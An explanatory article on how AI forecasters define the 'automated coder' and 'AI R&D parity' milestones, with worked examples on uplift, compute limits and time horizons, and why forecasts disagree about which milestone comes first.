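# Automated coder and AI R&D parity: how forecasters define the two milestones and why they disagree about which comes first

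## What are the two milestones, and why do forecasters date them?

The automated coder and AI R&D parity are two milestones in automating AI R&D, the research and engineering that AI companies do to build better AI systems. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has reached AI R&D parity when losing all its human researchers and engineers would slow its progress less than losing its AI.

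Most published forecasts put the automated coder before parity. That order looks inevitable at first, because coding is one part of AI research and AI should master it before matching the whole. But forecasters also describe the automated coder as the full automation of coding, which sounds as if human programmers would have nothing left to do, whereas AI could reach parity while humans remain better at many parts of research. On that reading, parity is the lower bar and should come first. A reader asked about this in a comment on Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay on software engineering ("SWE") by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose chart gave the automated coder a higher probability than parity in every year.

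Greenblatt took the idea of parity from Ajeya Cotra, who explains it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, using farming as an example. She estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers lost all their machines, but by 100% if there were no farmers, because tractors don't work fields on their own. Farming therefore has not reached parity, even though it depends heavily on machines.

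### The work of AI research

Staff at AI companies spend much of their time programming, but they also have to decide what is worth programming. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two main roles, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get some of the company's computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets.

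Suppose a team suspects that reordering the training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone had to think of this idea and judge it more promising than the other twenty on the list. Someone then writes the code to reorder the data and starts a small training run. If the model's score goes up by a point, someone has to decide whether the gain is real, whether it would hold in a much larger run, and what to try next. An AI that codes perfectly but does nothing else could only write the code and start the run.

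Forecasters use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging what their results mean. A researcher with good taste drops the data-ordering idea after one small test, while a colleague without it spends a month of computing time on the idea. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research taste as separate abilities because automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while automating taste lets it choose better ones.

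The usual measure of how much faster coding helps a researcher is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. An engineer who finishes in one day what used to take three has an uplift of 3. Kwa (2026) estimates the uplift of researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the simplest of his models, which he borrows from economics, uplift equals M^β, where M is the growth in the quantity of code and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

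The result depends on how well extra code can replace extra thought. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, no increase in coding speed could more than double a researcher's output, since the half of the work that isn't coding would take as long as before. Kwa rules this case out for Anthropic because the quantity of code there grew eightfold, and under fixed proportions it could not have more than doubled either. His argument holds only if a line of code is worth about as much as it used to be, and he gives reasons to doubt that. AI may write longer code for the same function, and people may ask it for things they barely need. Colleagues of his used AI to diagram the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, which nobody would have programmed by hand. For a similar reason, METR (2026) surveyed people who work with AI tools and tried to separate the gain in speed from the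 gain in value to the respondent's team.

Faster researchers also do not speed up research by the same factor, because experiments need compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips), and productive researchers may still have to wait for it. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of R&D scales with the speedup of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth of compute to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for progress to go twice as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger deal than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive.

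### Why forecasters watch this work in particular

Unlike work in law or accounting, AI research improves the AI that does it, so better systems do more of the research and yield still better systems sooner. The forecaster Eli Lifland describes this loop in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Cotra expects AI research and AI production (chips, factories, power plants and the rest of the supply chain) to set the pace for every other sector. She argues that a company with AI at parity in research would in effect have millions of researchers instead of today's thousands. She expects them to develop AI that learns new skills from far less data, including the skills needed to run robots and factories.

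Forecasters call the period after AI begins to do AI R&D itself "takeoff". Progress may accelerate during this period. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and others published in April 2025, takeoff lasts about a year, from the automation of coding to AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The acceleration could also fade, because good ideas become harder to find as research advances. In some of the AI Futures Project's own simulations, it fades until the company obtains more compute.

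Some experts at the Georgetown workshop expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation, while others expected a slower climb and an early plateau. Sceptics consider using AI in research as ordinary as using a modern programming language instead of machine code. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works. Participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible and warrants preparation now. They worried most that people would understand less of the research process and have less time to react to its results.

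OpenAI states in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. In November 2026 the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published the results of an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still controlled the process. In a response that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rate of progress matters because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

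### From "AGI" to narrower milestones

For years the standard question was when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The term roughly means AI that can do most of what people do with their minds, but forecasts depend heavily on the exact definition. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. By January 2026 people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Cotra recounts in Planned Obsolescence that the policy writer Dean Ball had called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least AGI by OpenAI's definition ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"). She and others disputed this, and she asked for clearer milestones.

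Vague definitions matter more as the expected date gets closer. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks a milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Cotra observes that when this date is only a few years off, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the time to the median. If a stricter definition adds two years, a twenty-year forecast grows by only a tenth, but a two-year forecast doubles. Cotra guesses, for example, that AI will be able to do some AI research without human help, however slowly and clumsily, within a couple of years, but that parity could take a couple of years more.

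Some changes of wording matter less. Greenblatt put the chance of parity by the end of 2028 at 30% and the chance of full automation by then at perhaps 26%. By full automation, he means that firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. The small gap makes sense for someone who expects AI to move quickly from parity to full automation. A forecaster who expected the last few human tasks to take a long time to automate would need to give two quite different numbers.

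People who compare "timelines" are still often dating different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these debates, lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the moment when humans drop out of AI research and the last point at which human decisions could still change the outcome. The automated coder and parity are narrower than most items on such lists. Each concerns one kind of work at one company and is defined by a choice that a manager could imagine facing. No company will dismiss its whole staff to find out whether it has reached a milestone, so forecasters have to infer this from other evidence.

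### The forecasters and their yardsticks

The automated coder milestone comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group and writes its regular forecasts with Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The group began with a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which is roughly an AI that does every coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The group pushed its forecast dates back at the end of 2025. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called the *AI 2027* narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Since November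 2026 the group has concentrated on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which would do all AI research work better than the best human researchers.

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and forecasts both the automated coder and parity. He also built software for directing teams of AI agents and has used it to try to automate parts of safety research. Cotra works at METR and forecasts parity. In 2020 she wrote an influential report that used the computation needed to train something like a human brain to estimate when AGI would arrive. Thomas Kwa, who made the uplift estimate, also works at METR, but he presents its assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others there disagree.

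Forecasters often use two measures. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR devised the measure because AI systems soon score near the maximum on ordinary benchmarks, and the next benchmark has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR put three sets of tasks on one scale, from programming steps that take a second to research problems designed for eight hours of expert work. Greenblatt cautions that, in practice, the 50% reflects a mixture of tasks that are easy and hard for the AI far more than random failure on any given task.

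Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Cotra's 2020 report used it to put hardware and algorithmic progress on one scale, and the AI Futures Project dates the automated coder by estimating how much effective compute it would take. The group first based that estimate on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now also use coding uplift and company revenue.

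The gap between two median forecasts is a poor guide to the time between the events. Suppose the first milestone has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the second then takes one or ten more years with the same odds, independently. The median for the first milestone is one year. Both steps take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for the second milestone is eleven years. The medians are ten years apart, but the most likely wait and the median wait between the milestones are both one year. In Greenblatt's actual forecasts, the medians for parity and for AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task are about three and a half years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, his median for the wait between them is around 1.75 years.

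## What exactly counts as an automated coder?

The automated coder milestone developed from an earlier and more demanding one, the superhuman coder, which Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic defined in April 2025 for the timelines forecast of AI 2027. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 copies of an AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI must be able to do any coding task that this engineer does, as well as tasks from the specialist field of any researcher at the company.

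A company with 200 research engineers would therefore have to run 6,000 copies, and each copy would finish in one working day what takes the best engineer six weeks. Lifland and Jurkovic measure speed by the time taken to finish a task, so an AI that wrote code a thousand times as fast as a person but kept having to start again could still fail. The 30-fold speed is an average, so the AI may be slower than that at some tasks, but it must be able to do every task the best engineer can.

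The 5% limit is roughly the share of compute that Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI companies to be using for automated research by then. Without some limit, a company could meet the definition by running a slow and wasteful AI on all its chips, leaving none for experiments.

In a correction from December 2025, the forecast equates these requirements with a 27,000-fold increase in the number of workers. Having 30 times as many copies counts as a factor of 30, and working 30 times as fast counts as a factor of 30², or 900, which multiply to 27,000. Speed counts for more on the assumption that a faster worker is worth more than extra workers. This is plausible because members of a large team have to divide up the work and wait for one another's results, while a single fast worker doesn't.

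"Coding" here means carrying out experiments in software. It doesn't include thinking of the experiments or deciding which to run first, so an AI with no research taste could be a superhuman coder. But Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much taste as the median researcher at a leading AI company. A footnote to the forecast puts its taste at about the 80th percentile, with a 20% chance that it would match or exceed the best researcher.

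The appendix has a simpler standard that leaves out speed and cost. The AI must do as good a job overall as all the company's programmers combined "at their current work". To estimate how far away this was, the forecasters divided the remaining progress into steps. The AI first has to handle month-long projects with clear instructions and tests that show whether the code works. It then has to cope with more than 500,000 lines of existing code, work from a vague description without ready-made tests, manage several connected projects and do the exact projects that AI companies pursue. The 30-fold requirements come after these steps.

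### From superhuman to automated

The AI Futures Project made the automated coder its main coding milestone in December 2025, when it published the AI Futures Model. It describes an automated coder as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model uses a more exact definition, given in a footnote. An AI qualifies if, dropped "into present day" and working alone on 5% of the company's compute, it would be as productive as the company's human coders working without any AI.

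By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues were describing the milestone in terms of a choice between laying off the engineers and giving up AI. This "lay-off test" rests on the same comparison as the "present-day test" in the footnote. Let H be the pace of coding with engineers and no AI, A the pace with AI and no engineers, and B the pace with both. A company drops from B to H if it gives up AI and from B to A if it lays off its engineers, so it will prefer the lay-offs if A is greater than H, whatever the value of B. The present-day test also depends on whether A is at least as great as H.

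For example, suppose H is 1, A is 1.1 and B is 20. Laying off the engineers would slow coding from 20 to 1.1, but the AI still counts as an automated coder because giving it up would slow coding even more, to 1. The engineers are extremely valuable, and they may be far better than the AI at some of the work. "Full automation of coding" therefore means only that coding could continue without human coders at the pace they used to reach by themselves, regardless of how much faster it would go if they stayed.

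The main difference from the superhuman coder, which can do everything the best engineer can, is that an automated coder can be poor at some tasks and make up the time on others. It still has to do every essential task, since nobody else is there to do it. The AI Futures Project's summer 2026 update describes the milestone as the point at which AIs alone can do "the full spectrum of tasks" and a company would rather hire only AIs than only humans.

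In the same update, Lifland calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger". "Somewhat" seems to make more sense as a statement about time than about labour, since the requirement is equivalent to 27,000 times as many workers. In the 2025 forecast, Lifland allowed 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate to get from an AI that codes at human cost and speed to one that meets the 30-fold requirements. Jurkovic allowed 6 months, and forecasters from the firm FutureSearch allowed 13.5. According to the December 2025 correction, Lifland should have arrived at 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data he used. If the cost of running AI falls as quickly as these estimates imply, a difference in labour this large takes only a year or two to close.

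The change of milestone can still mislead people who compare old and new forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 at the time of *AI 2027*, and his median for the automated coder in April 2026 was mid-2028. The dates are close, but the newer one is for an easier milestone, so he probably expected slower progress than he had a year earlier.

### Today's engineers or future ones?

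The lay-off test and the present-day test can give different results as a company changes, because the lay-off test depends on the engineers the company employs at the time. If a company with 1,000 engineers dismisses 900 of them because AI can do most of their work, H becomes the pace at which the remaining 100 could code without AI, perhaps a tenth of what it was. The same AI may then pass the lay-off test without having improved. Hiring another 1,000 engineers instead would make the test harder to pass.

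The engineers' skills matter as well as their number. People who have spent two years supervising AI may have become slow at writing code by hand, and they may be unfamiliar with a codebase that AI wrote. Taking away their AI would then hurt the company more than it would have before the company came to rely on it. This dependence makes the AI look more capable on the lay-off test, although it is little evidence of what the AI can do by itself.

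The present-day test avoids these problems by holding the company fixed, but its baseline is clear only if everyone means the same date by "present day". A company had different staff, code and computing power in December 2025 than it did a year later. Forecasters tracking progress towards one milestone therefore need to choose a date and keep to it. The humans in the comparison also have no AI coding assistants, so the bar is lower than it would be if they had the AI tools of late 2025.

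Compute causes a similar difficulty. An AI that needs 15% of a company's present compute to match its engineers fails the present-day test, which allows only 5%. If the company triples its compute over the next year, the same AI will need only 5% of the new supply. A manager deciding whom to lay off that year might well choose the engineers, even though the AI would still fail the test with the company's original compute. The lay-off wording sets no compute limit, so the manager would have to weigh what the AI costs against what it does.

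### Who is a coder?

The definitions also use different words for the people AI would replace. The 2025 forecast counts "research engineers" when it sets the number of copies and refers to "programmers" in its appendix. The December 2025 model uses "coding staff" and "human coders", and the lay-off test uses "software engineers". These terms don't all cover the same people at a company where research scientists also write code.

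A company might have 300 engineers who program full time and 200 researchers who program half the time. If it lays off only the engineers, it keeps the equivalent of 100 full-time programmers. The remaining researchers know the code and can repair whatever the AI gets wrong, so the AI isn't working alone. If the company lays off everyone who programs, it also loses the people who decide what to research, and the test for an automated coder comes close to the test for AI R&D parity.

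One commenter on the milestone suggested removing all staff "best described as individual contributors to the lab's engineering", meaning people who build software themselves and don't manage others. This rule is workable, but it leaves researchers and engineering managers in place. Another option is to keep everyone and forbid them to write code. That would fit the model's separation of coding from research taste, but the milestone would no longer involve a choice about lay-offs.

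The remaining staff must be allowed to give the AI some instructions, since choosing experiments isn't part of coding. A researcher could just ask the AI to find out whether reordering the training data improves a model's mathematics, or she could write ten pages on which files to change and how to test them, which is much of an engineer's job. The 2025 forecast required the AI to work from only a vague description of what a project should deliver. Lifland thought getting there from an AI that needed clear instructions and tests would take 6 months of progress, Jurkovic thought 3, and the FutureSearch forecasters thought about 18. The descriptions of the automated coder give no comparable rule, so two forecasters could differ by a year because they imagine different instructions.

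Reviewing code raises the same problem. A researcher who checks whether an experiment's result makes sense is doing research, but if she also has to read every code change and find the bugs, she is doing work the company used to pay engineers to do. Under a strict version of the test, that review would count as coding, and the AI would have to manage without it to pass.

### Would a hundredfold speed-up count?

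One reader asked the forecasters whether AI might make software development 10 or 100 times as fast while some unsolved weakness still kept companies from laying off their engineers, and whether they would count that as automated coding. Whether it would count depends on how badly the AI would do the engineers' remaining work without them.

Suppose a project would take engineers 100 days without AI. With AI, 99 days' worth of the work gets done in almost no time, and the engineers finish the rest in one day, so the project goes 100 times as fast. If the company then removes the engineers and the AI needs 50 days for the part that took them one, the whole project takes 50 days. That is 50 times as long as with the engineers' help, but still twice as fast as the engineers working without AI, so the AI counts as an automated coder. It would not count if it needed 200 days for that part or couldn't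 do it at all.

More generally, let U be the speed-up that engineers get from AI, and assume that the AI's own share of the work takes almost no time. The engineers' share is then 1/U of the original work. The AI passes if it takes less than U times as long as the engineers to do that share. With a 10-fold speed-up, for example, it can be up to ten times as slow as they are at the remaining tasks. A larger speed-up therefore makes the test easier to pass, but an AI that can't do one essential task fails whatever the speed-up.

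A reader of the AI Futures Project blog made a similar point in objecting to the use of uplift to predict the automated coder. The reader argued that however much AI multiplies each programmer's output, zero programmers still produce nothing, so evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence of people working faster. The reply was that AI is already taking over more and more of the coding work and will continue until it can do all of it alone, so uplift can indicate how far the transition has gone.

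The reply is reasonable if AI gets better at the last few tasks while it speeds up the others. It would fail if one kind of task stayed out of reach. Measuring uplift alone wouldn't reveal this until late, because engineers who spend only a hundredth of their former time on a project can still be essential to it. The reader suggested looking directly for signs that AI can work without human coders. One could check how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully release software, or whether hiring people who can't code starts to increase a company's code output.

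The same reader wondered who would direct the AI after the coders had gone. Having AI write a component that a programmer has planned, in a codebase the programmer has prepared, is different from having a manager say what the system should do and leave the planning to the AI. The reader found it plausible that managers who understand code could soon work the second way, but asked where a company without coders would find such managers.

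On the day of the lay-offs, the company would still have many managers and researchers who learned to program years earlier and remember how. The shortage would come later, when they left and there were no engineers to promote. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how long the company has to go without human coders, which the lay-off test doesn't specify. With help from experienced managers, an AI might keep a company going for three months but not for ten years. The effect of giving up AI instead would also change over time, because the company could gradually hire more engineers.

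On reflection, the reader decided that the problem could make uplift misleading in either direction. Programmers' speed-up might level off while people who can't program kept gaining, so managers would start turning to AI first long before programmers reached the 32-fold speed-up that the model associates with the milestone. Or the best programmers might speed up by far more than 32-fold before any manager could do without them.

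### A choice that no company faces

A reader of an earlier update on the AI Futures Project blog objected to the lay-off test. Near the threshold, the reader argued, a company would suffer badly and perhaps go out of business whichever option it chose, so two forecasters who disagreed about whether AI had reached the milestone couldn't settle the matter by imagining what would happen next. The reader also described a range of situations that the test might refer to. Losing the engineers could be catastrophic, it could be a serious setback that the company survives, or the company could already have let them go because they were no longer worth their salaries. Unless companies pass through this range quickly, it isn't clear which point the forecasters mean.

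The comparison between A and H answers part of this objection. The milestone comes when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the engineers, even if losing the engineers would still be catastrophic. The objection that nobody can observe the choice is harder to answer. One of the forecasters agreed that the milestone had these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, adding that the group had considered several alternatives and thought them all worse.

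Another reader proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. This reader argued that labour laws make lay-offs a poor measure, whereas a company that spends nearly as much on AI as on its engineers' salaries must value the two about equally. Spending would be easier to observe, but it doesn't measure what a company would lose by going without AI or without its engineers. A company could spend as much on AI as on engineers even if the AI were useless without them, and an excellent automated coder could cost very little to run.

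Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who use the same definition, disagree about how capable an AI must be to meet it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs was one year, and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the difference partly to Kokotajlo accepting a lower success rate. They also measure the length of large projects differently. A project that takes 50 engineers a year can count as a one-year task or a 50-year task.

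The 125-year horizon is measured on METR's scale and is not the length of a typical assignment, so it is less absurd than it sounds. In 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks of about six months, which he converted to ten years on METR's tests. The two figures differ because real work has less clear feedback than the tests, and because the people whose times set the scale were often new to the code. METR had found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its own software as people who knew the code.

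Kokotajlo also argues that an automated coder doesn't have to manage the longest projects from the start, only tasks long enough for it to improve quickly, so that its time horizon stays ahead of whatever it has to do next. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument. When he replaced Kokotajlo's one year with his own 125 years and left the other settings alone, the model's forecast for the automated coder moved 14 months later.

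## What exactly counts as AI R&D parity?

Parity extends the automated coder's comparison from programming to all of AI R&D, so the company has to imagine losing its researchers as well as its engineers. AI would then have to choose the experiments and interpret the results itself. Since no researchers would be left to instruct the AI, forecasters don't need to settle how detailed their instructions may be.

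### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra places parity between two other thresholds, adequacy and supremacy. A sector of the economy reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without any people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. She applies all three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones.

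Let H, A and B now stand for the pace of all AI R&D when it is done by people alone, by AI alone and by both together. Adequacy means that A is above zero, parity means that A is greater than H, and supremacy means that A is greater than B.

Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, because its machines need people to operate them. Cotra thinks no major sector has ever reached it. Chess has reached supremacy, because computers alone would win more games per dollar than teams of computers and people. A person on such a team can still draw against a computer by accepting the machine's choice on every move, but then contributes nothing. Supremacy depends on cost as well as skill. If people cost nothing and never slowed the work down, removing them couldn't raise output.

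When Cotra wrote the essay in 2026, she thought AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there yet. She expected that AI agents left to run a company's research would get badly stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. But she thought tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to find out when AI research first reaches adequacy, because no company has a reason to hand over its research to AI that can barely do it.

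Cotra points out that the share of progress a company would lose without AI and the share it would lose without its people don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. A company that would lose 60% of its progress without AI could therefore lose more than 40% without its people. Let A be the pace of progress with AI alone, H the pace with people alone, and B the pace with both. Losing the people reduces the combined pace by a fraction 1 − A/B, and losing the AI reduces it by 1 − H/B. These add up to 100% only if A + H = B. In Cotra's farming example, they add up to more than 190%.

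Suppose an AI company's pace of progress is 1 with people alone, 2 with AI alone and 10 with both. Losing the people would slow it by 80% and losing the AI would slow it by 90%, so it has reached parity while still depending heavily on its staff. A company can also reach parity without depending so heavily on them. If a shortage of chips limited both people and AI, the pace might be 7 with people alone, 8 with AI alone and 10 with both. Losing the people would then slow the company by only 20%, and losing the AI by 30%. Cotra expects that losing the people would in practice slow progress substantially, because they will probably still be better than AI at many important parts of the work.

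### Who has to go?

In Greenblatt's more specific version for Redwood Research, the leading AI company reaches parity when reverting to 2020-era AI would hurt it more than firing everyone there who can program or has done machine-learning research.

This would include a former engineer who is now a vice-president, and a product manager who occasionally writes scripts. It would spare lawyers and salespeople who can't program, as well as outside contractors who write or grade training examples. A chief executive with no technical background could still ask the AI for a better model, but would struggle to tell whether the AI's plan made sense.

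The test would be easier to pass if a few experienced researchers stayed. When Greenblatt set AI agents to work on huge programming projects, they often made mistakes that would be obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. He expected them to do much better with about 15 minutes of human advice a day. If he is right, a company that kept ten of its researchers could get far more out of the same AI than one that kept none.

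The choice of 2020 matters less for now, because there were no coding agents then, so going back to that year's AI is almost the same as giving up AI assistance. A later year would make parity harder to reach. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures how much AI speeds up research by comparing a company that has "post-2024 AIs" with one that doesn't. Taken literally, this lets people keep the chatbots of 2024, which would make them faster than researchers with the tools of 2020. AI working alone would then have more to match.

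Greenblatt's definition of parity also sets no limit on computing power, whereas the AI Futures Project's definition of the automated coder sets a 5% limit. AI workers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. By Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of R&D, if AI workers used half of the company's chips, the loss of experiments would slow research by 27%. The AI would then have to do about 1.8 times as much work as the human staff to match their pace.

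### Full automation and the superhuman AI researcher

Before she wrote about parity, Cotra forecast the "full automation" of AI R&D, meaning that firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. In Planned Obsolescence she calls the threshold arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. Greenblatt uses a stricter threshold of about 5%.

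At the company whose pace is 1 with people alone and 10 with people and AI together, AI reaches parity when its pace without people passes 1. It reaches full automation at 7.5 by Cotra's definition and at about 9.5 by Greenblatt's. If people and AI together managed only 2, those thresholds would fall to 1.5 and 1.9, much closer to parity. Better teamwork between people and AI therefore raises the pace AI needs for full automation but not for parity. For example, a tool that helped researchers direct their agents would raise the combined pace, B, without changing what either could do alone.

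Full automation doesn't strictly guarantee parity. If people alone could manage 8 out of 10, an AI that managed 7.6 would meet Cotra's condition but be worth less than the people. This could happen only if AI added little to what people already did, for instance because chips were so scarce that extra labour hardly helped.

People can also contribute more to research than a 25% slowdown suggests. With compute held constant, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress slows by 25% when a company loses about 41% of its effective research labour, and by 5% when it loses about 9%. In another post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra describes full automation as AI thinking up and carrying out all research, with "no humans necessary". That fits her threshold if "necessary" means only that research can continue without people, since bringing them back could still make it up to a third faster.

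Greenblatt has also used looser wording. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he describes AI that fully or virtually fully automates AI R&D as advancing the field without human help at a rate "at least comparable" to progress with human labour. This is roughly parity if the humans in the comparison work without AI, but close to full automation if they have AI to help them. He probably meant something nearer to full automation, since he later called parity a bit weaker than his earlier definition of full automation.

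The AI Futures Project uses a different kind of standard, the superhuman AI researcher. In the original version by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the AI has to do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for each of its researchers. The copies must also be able to match top researchers in other specialities. The number of researchers is a projection of how many the company would employ if it weren't automating research, so that layoffs don't make the standard easier to meet.

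In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped the 30-fold requirements. The newer test places the AI in a present-day company and compares its research taste with that of an imaginary staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one. The AI may use 1% of the company's compute for this test. It also has to qualify as an automated coder using 5% of the compute. The coding allowance is larger because people at AI companies currently spend more time on coding than on choosing experiments.

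Parity requires much less than the superhuman AI researcher milestone. An AI can reach parity despite choosing experiments badly if it carries them out quickly enough to compensate. A superhuman AI researcher can't use speed to make up for poor research taste, because taste is assessed separately. In a small survey of researchers at leading AI companies, Kokotajlo and Lifland found that a company's best researcher had about three times as much taste as its median one, judged by how quickly each learns from experiments. Matching a staff made up entirely of the best researchers is therefore far harder than matching a company's actual staff. An AI that could match a staff of the best researchers and also replace all the coders would almost certainly have passed parity already.

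The AI Futures Project summarizes the milestone as the point when all human researchers become obsolete. This summary goes a little beyond the project's own test, because an AI could match the best researcher's judgement without making that researcher useless. Two equally good scientists often have different ideas, and a company might still do better with both. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and calls this level of AI "superintelligence", a term the AI Futures Project reserves for AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

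### What do the companies say they are building?

AI companies and their staff usually describe what a future system will be able to do, not whether the company would rather lose that system or its employees. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its planned automated AI researcher an internal goal for March 2028 and said the company might completely fail to meet it.

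OpenAI also set itself an easier goal, an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an intern could be extremely useful without bringing AI research even to adequacy, because people would still decide what it should do. A fully automated researcher would come much closer to parity, but a lot would depend on how many chips each copy needed. If one copy did the work of an average researcher and needed a tenth of the company's chips, the company could replace at most ten people.

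In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecasts "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning AI that could plausibly build its own successor. He gives no minimum speed, so an AI that would take three years to build a successor would meet his description even if the company's researchers could build the same successor in one year without AI. That company would be far from parity. Clark's milestone is closer to adequacy, although building a better version of a leading model is much more than making some progress.

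Clark doubts that the AI would have to be very creative. He says researchers mostly take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks and fix it. An AI without original ideas could do the same, though more slowly than one with them. He thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but he leaves open how much of the research it can do. He also expects the first examples of a model training its successor from start to finish to involve smaller models, because the leading ones cost far more and take many people to build. A small-scale success would be impressive but wouldn't establish parity, which concerns everything the leading company does to improve its AI.

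Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt infers in his Redwood Research essay that such an AI could fully or almost fully automate AI R&D, along with most office jobs that people can do remotely. A company that had built one would almost certainly be past parity. But an AI could bring a company to parity even if it knew little biology and wrote novels badly.

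### What would going back to 2020 take away?

The hardest part of Greenblatt's test is deciding which uses of AI the company would lose. AI companies use AI to help their staff, but also to train new models. They train new models on text written by other models (synthetic data), have AI grade the new models' answers during training, and let them practise on simulated tasks with automatic scoring (environments), which AI can help build. Greenblatt's short definition of parity doesn't separate these uses from the help researchers get with their own work, so readers have to infer whether the company would lose them too.

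Kokotajlo and Lifland faced a similar problem when they defined how much AI speeds up research. In their comparison case without AI, models may still have a "static role" in training. They can produce synthetic data, and researchers can train a new model on an older one's outputs (distillation). Researchers can also run experiments on AI, but they can't use AI to improve the training process or to think of, choose or carry out experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to count only the kinds of work that human researchers do, and they admitted that their rules were inelegant.

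If parity followed the same rules, the company would lose its AI researchers but keep its AI graders. Designing a new practice environment is a research engineer's job, so people would have to do it without AI, but the AI grader inside an existing environment could keep working. It is unclear how much the company would lose by designing environments without AI. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt isn't sure how well AI can do this job, because it is hard to check whether an environment is any good and nobody knows how much harm the flawed ones do.

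The phrase "reverting to 2020-era AI" sounds more drastic than this. Taken literally, it would also stop the grading and the synthetic data, and the company would have to pay people to write and mark training examples or do without them. It might even take away the models that the researchers are trying to improve, forcing them to start again from the models of 2020. This last reading can't be right, because it would credit AI workers with almost everything the company had achieved since 2020, when people did much of the work.

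A fairer rule would treat both halves of the test alike. A company that fires its researchers keeps the code and datasets they have already made, so a company that gives up AI should keep the models and data it already has and lose only the work that AI would have done from then on.

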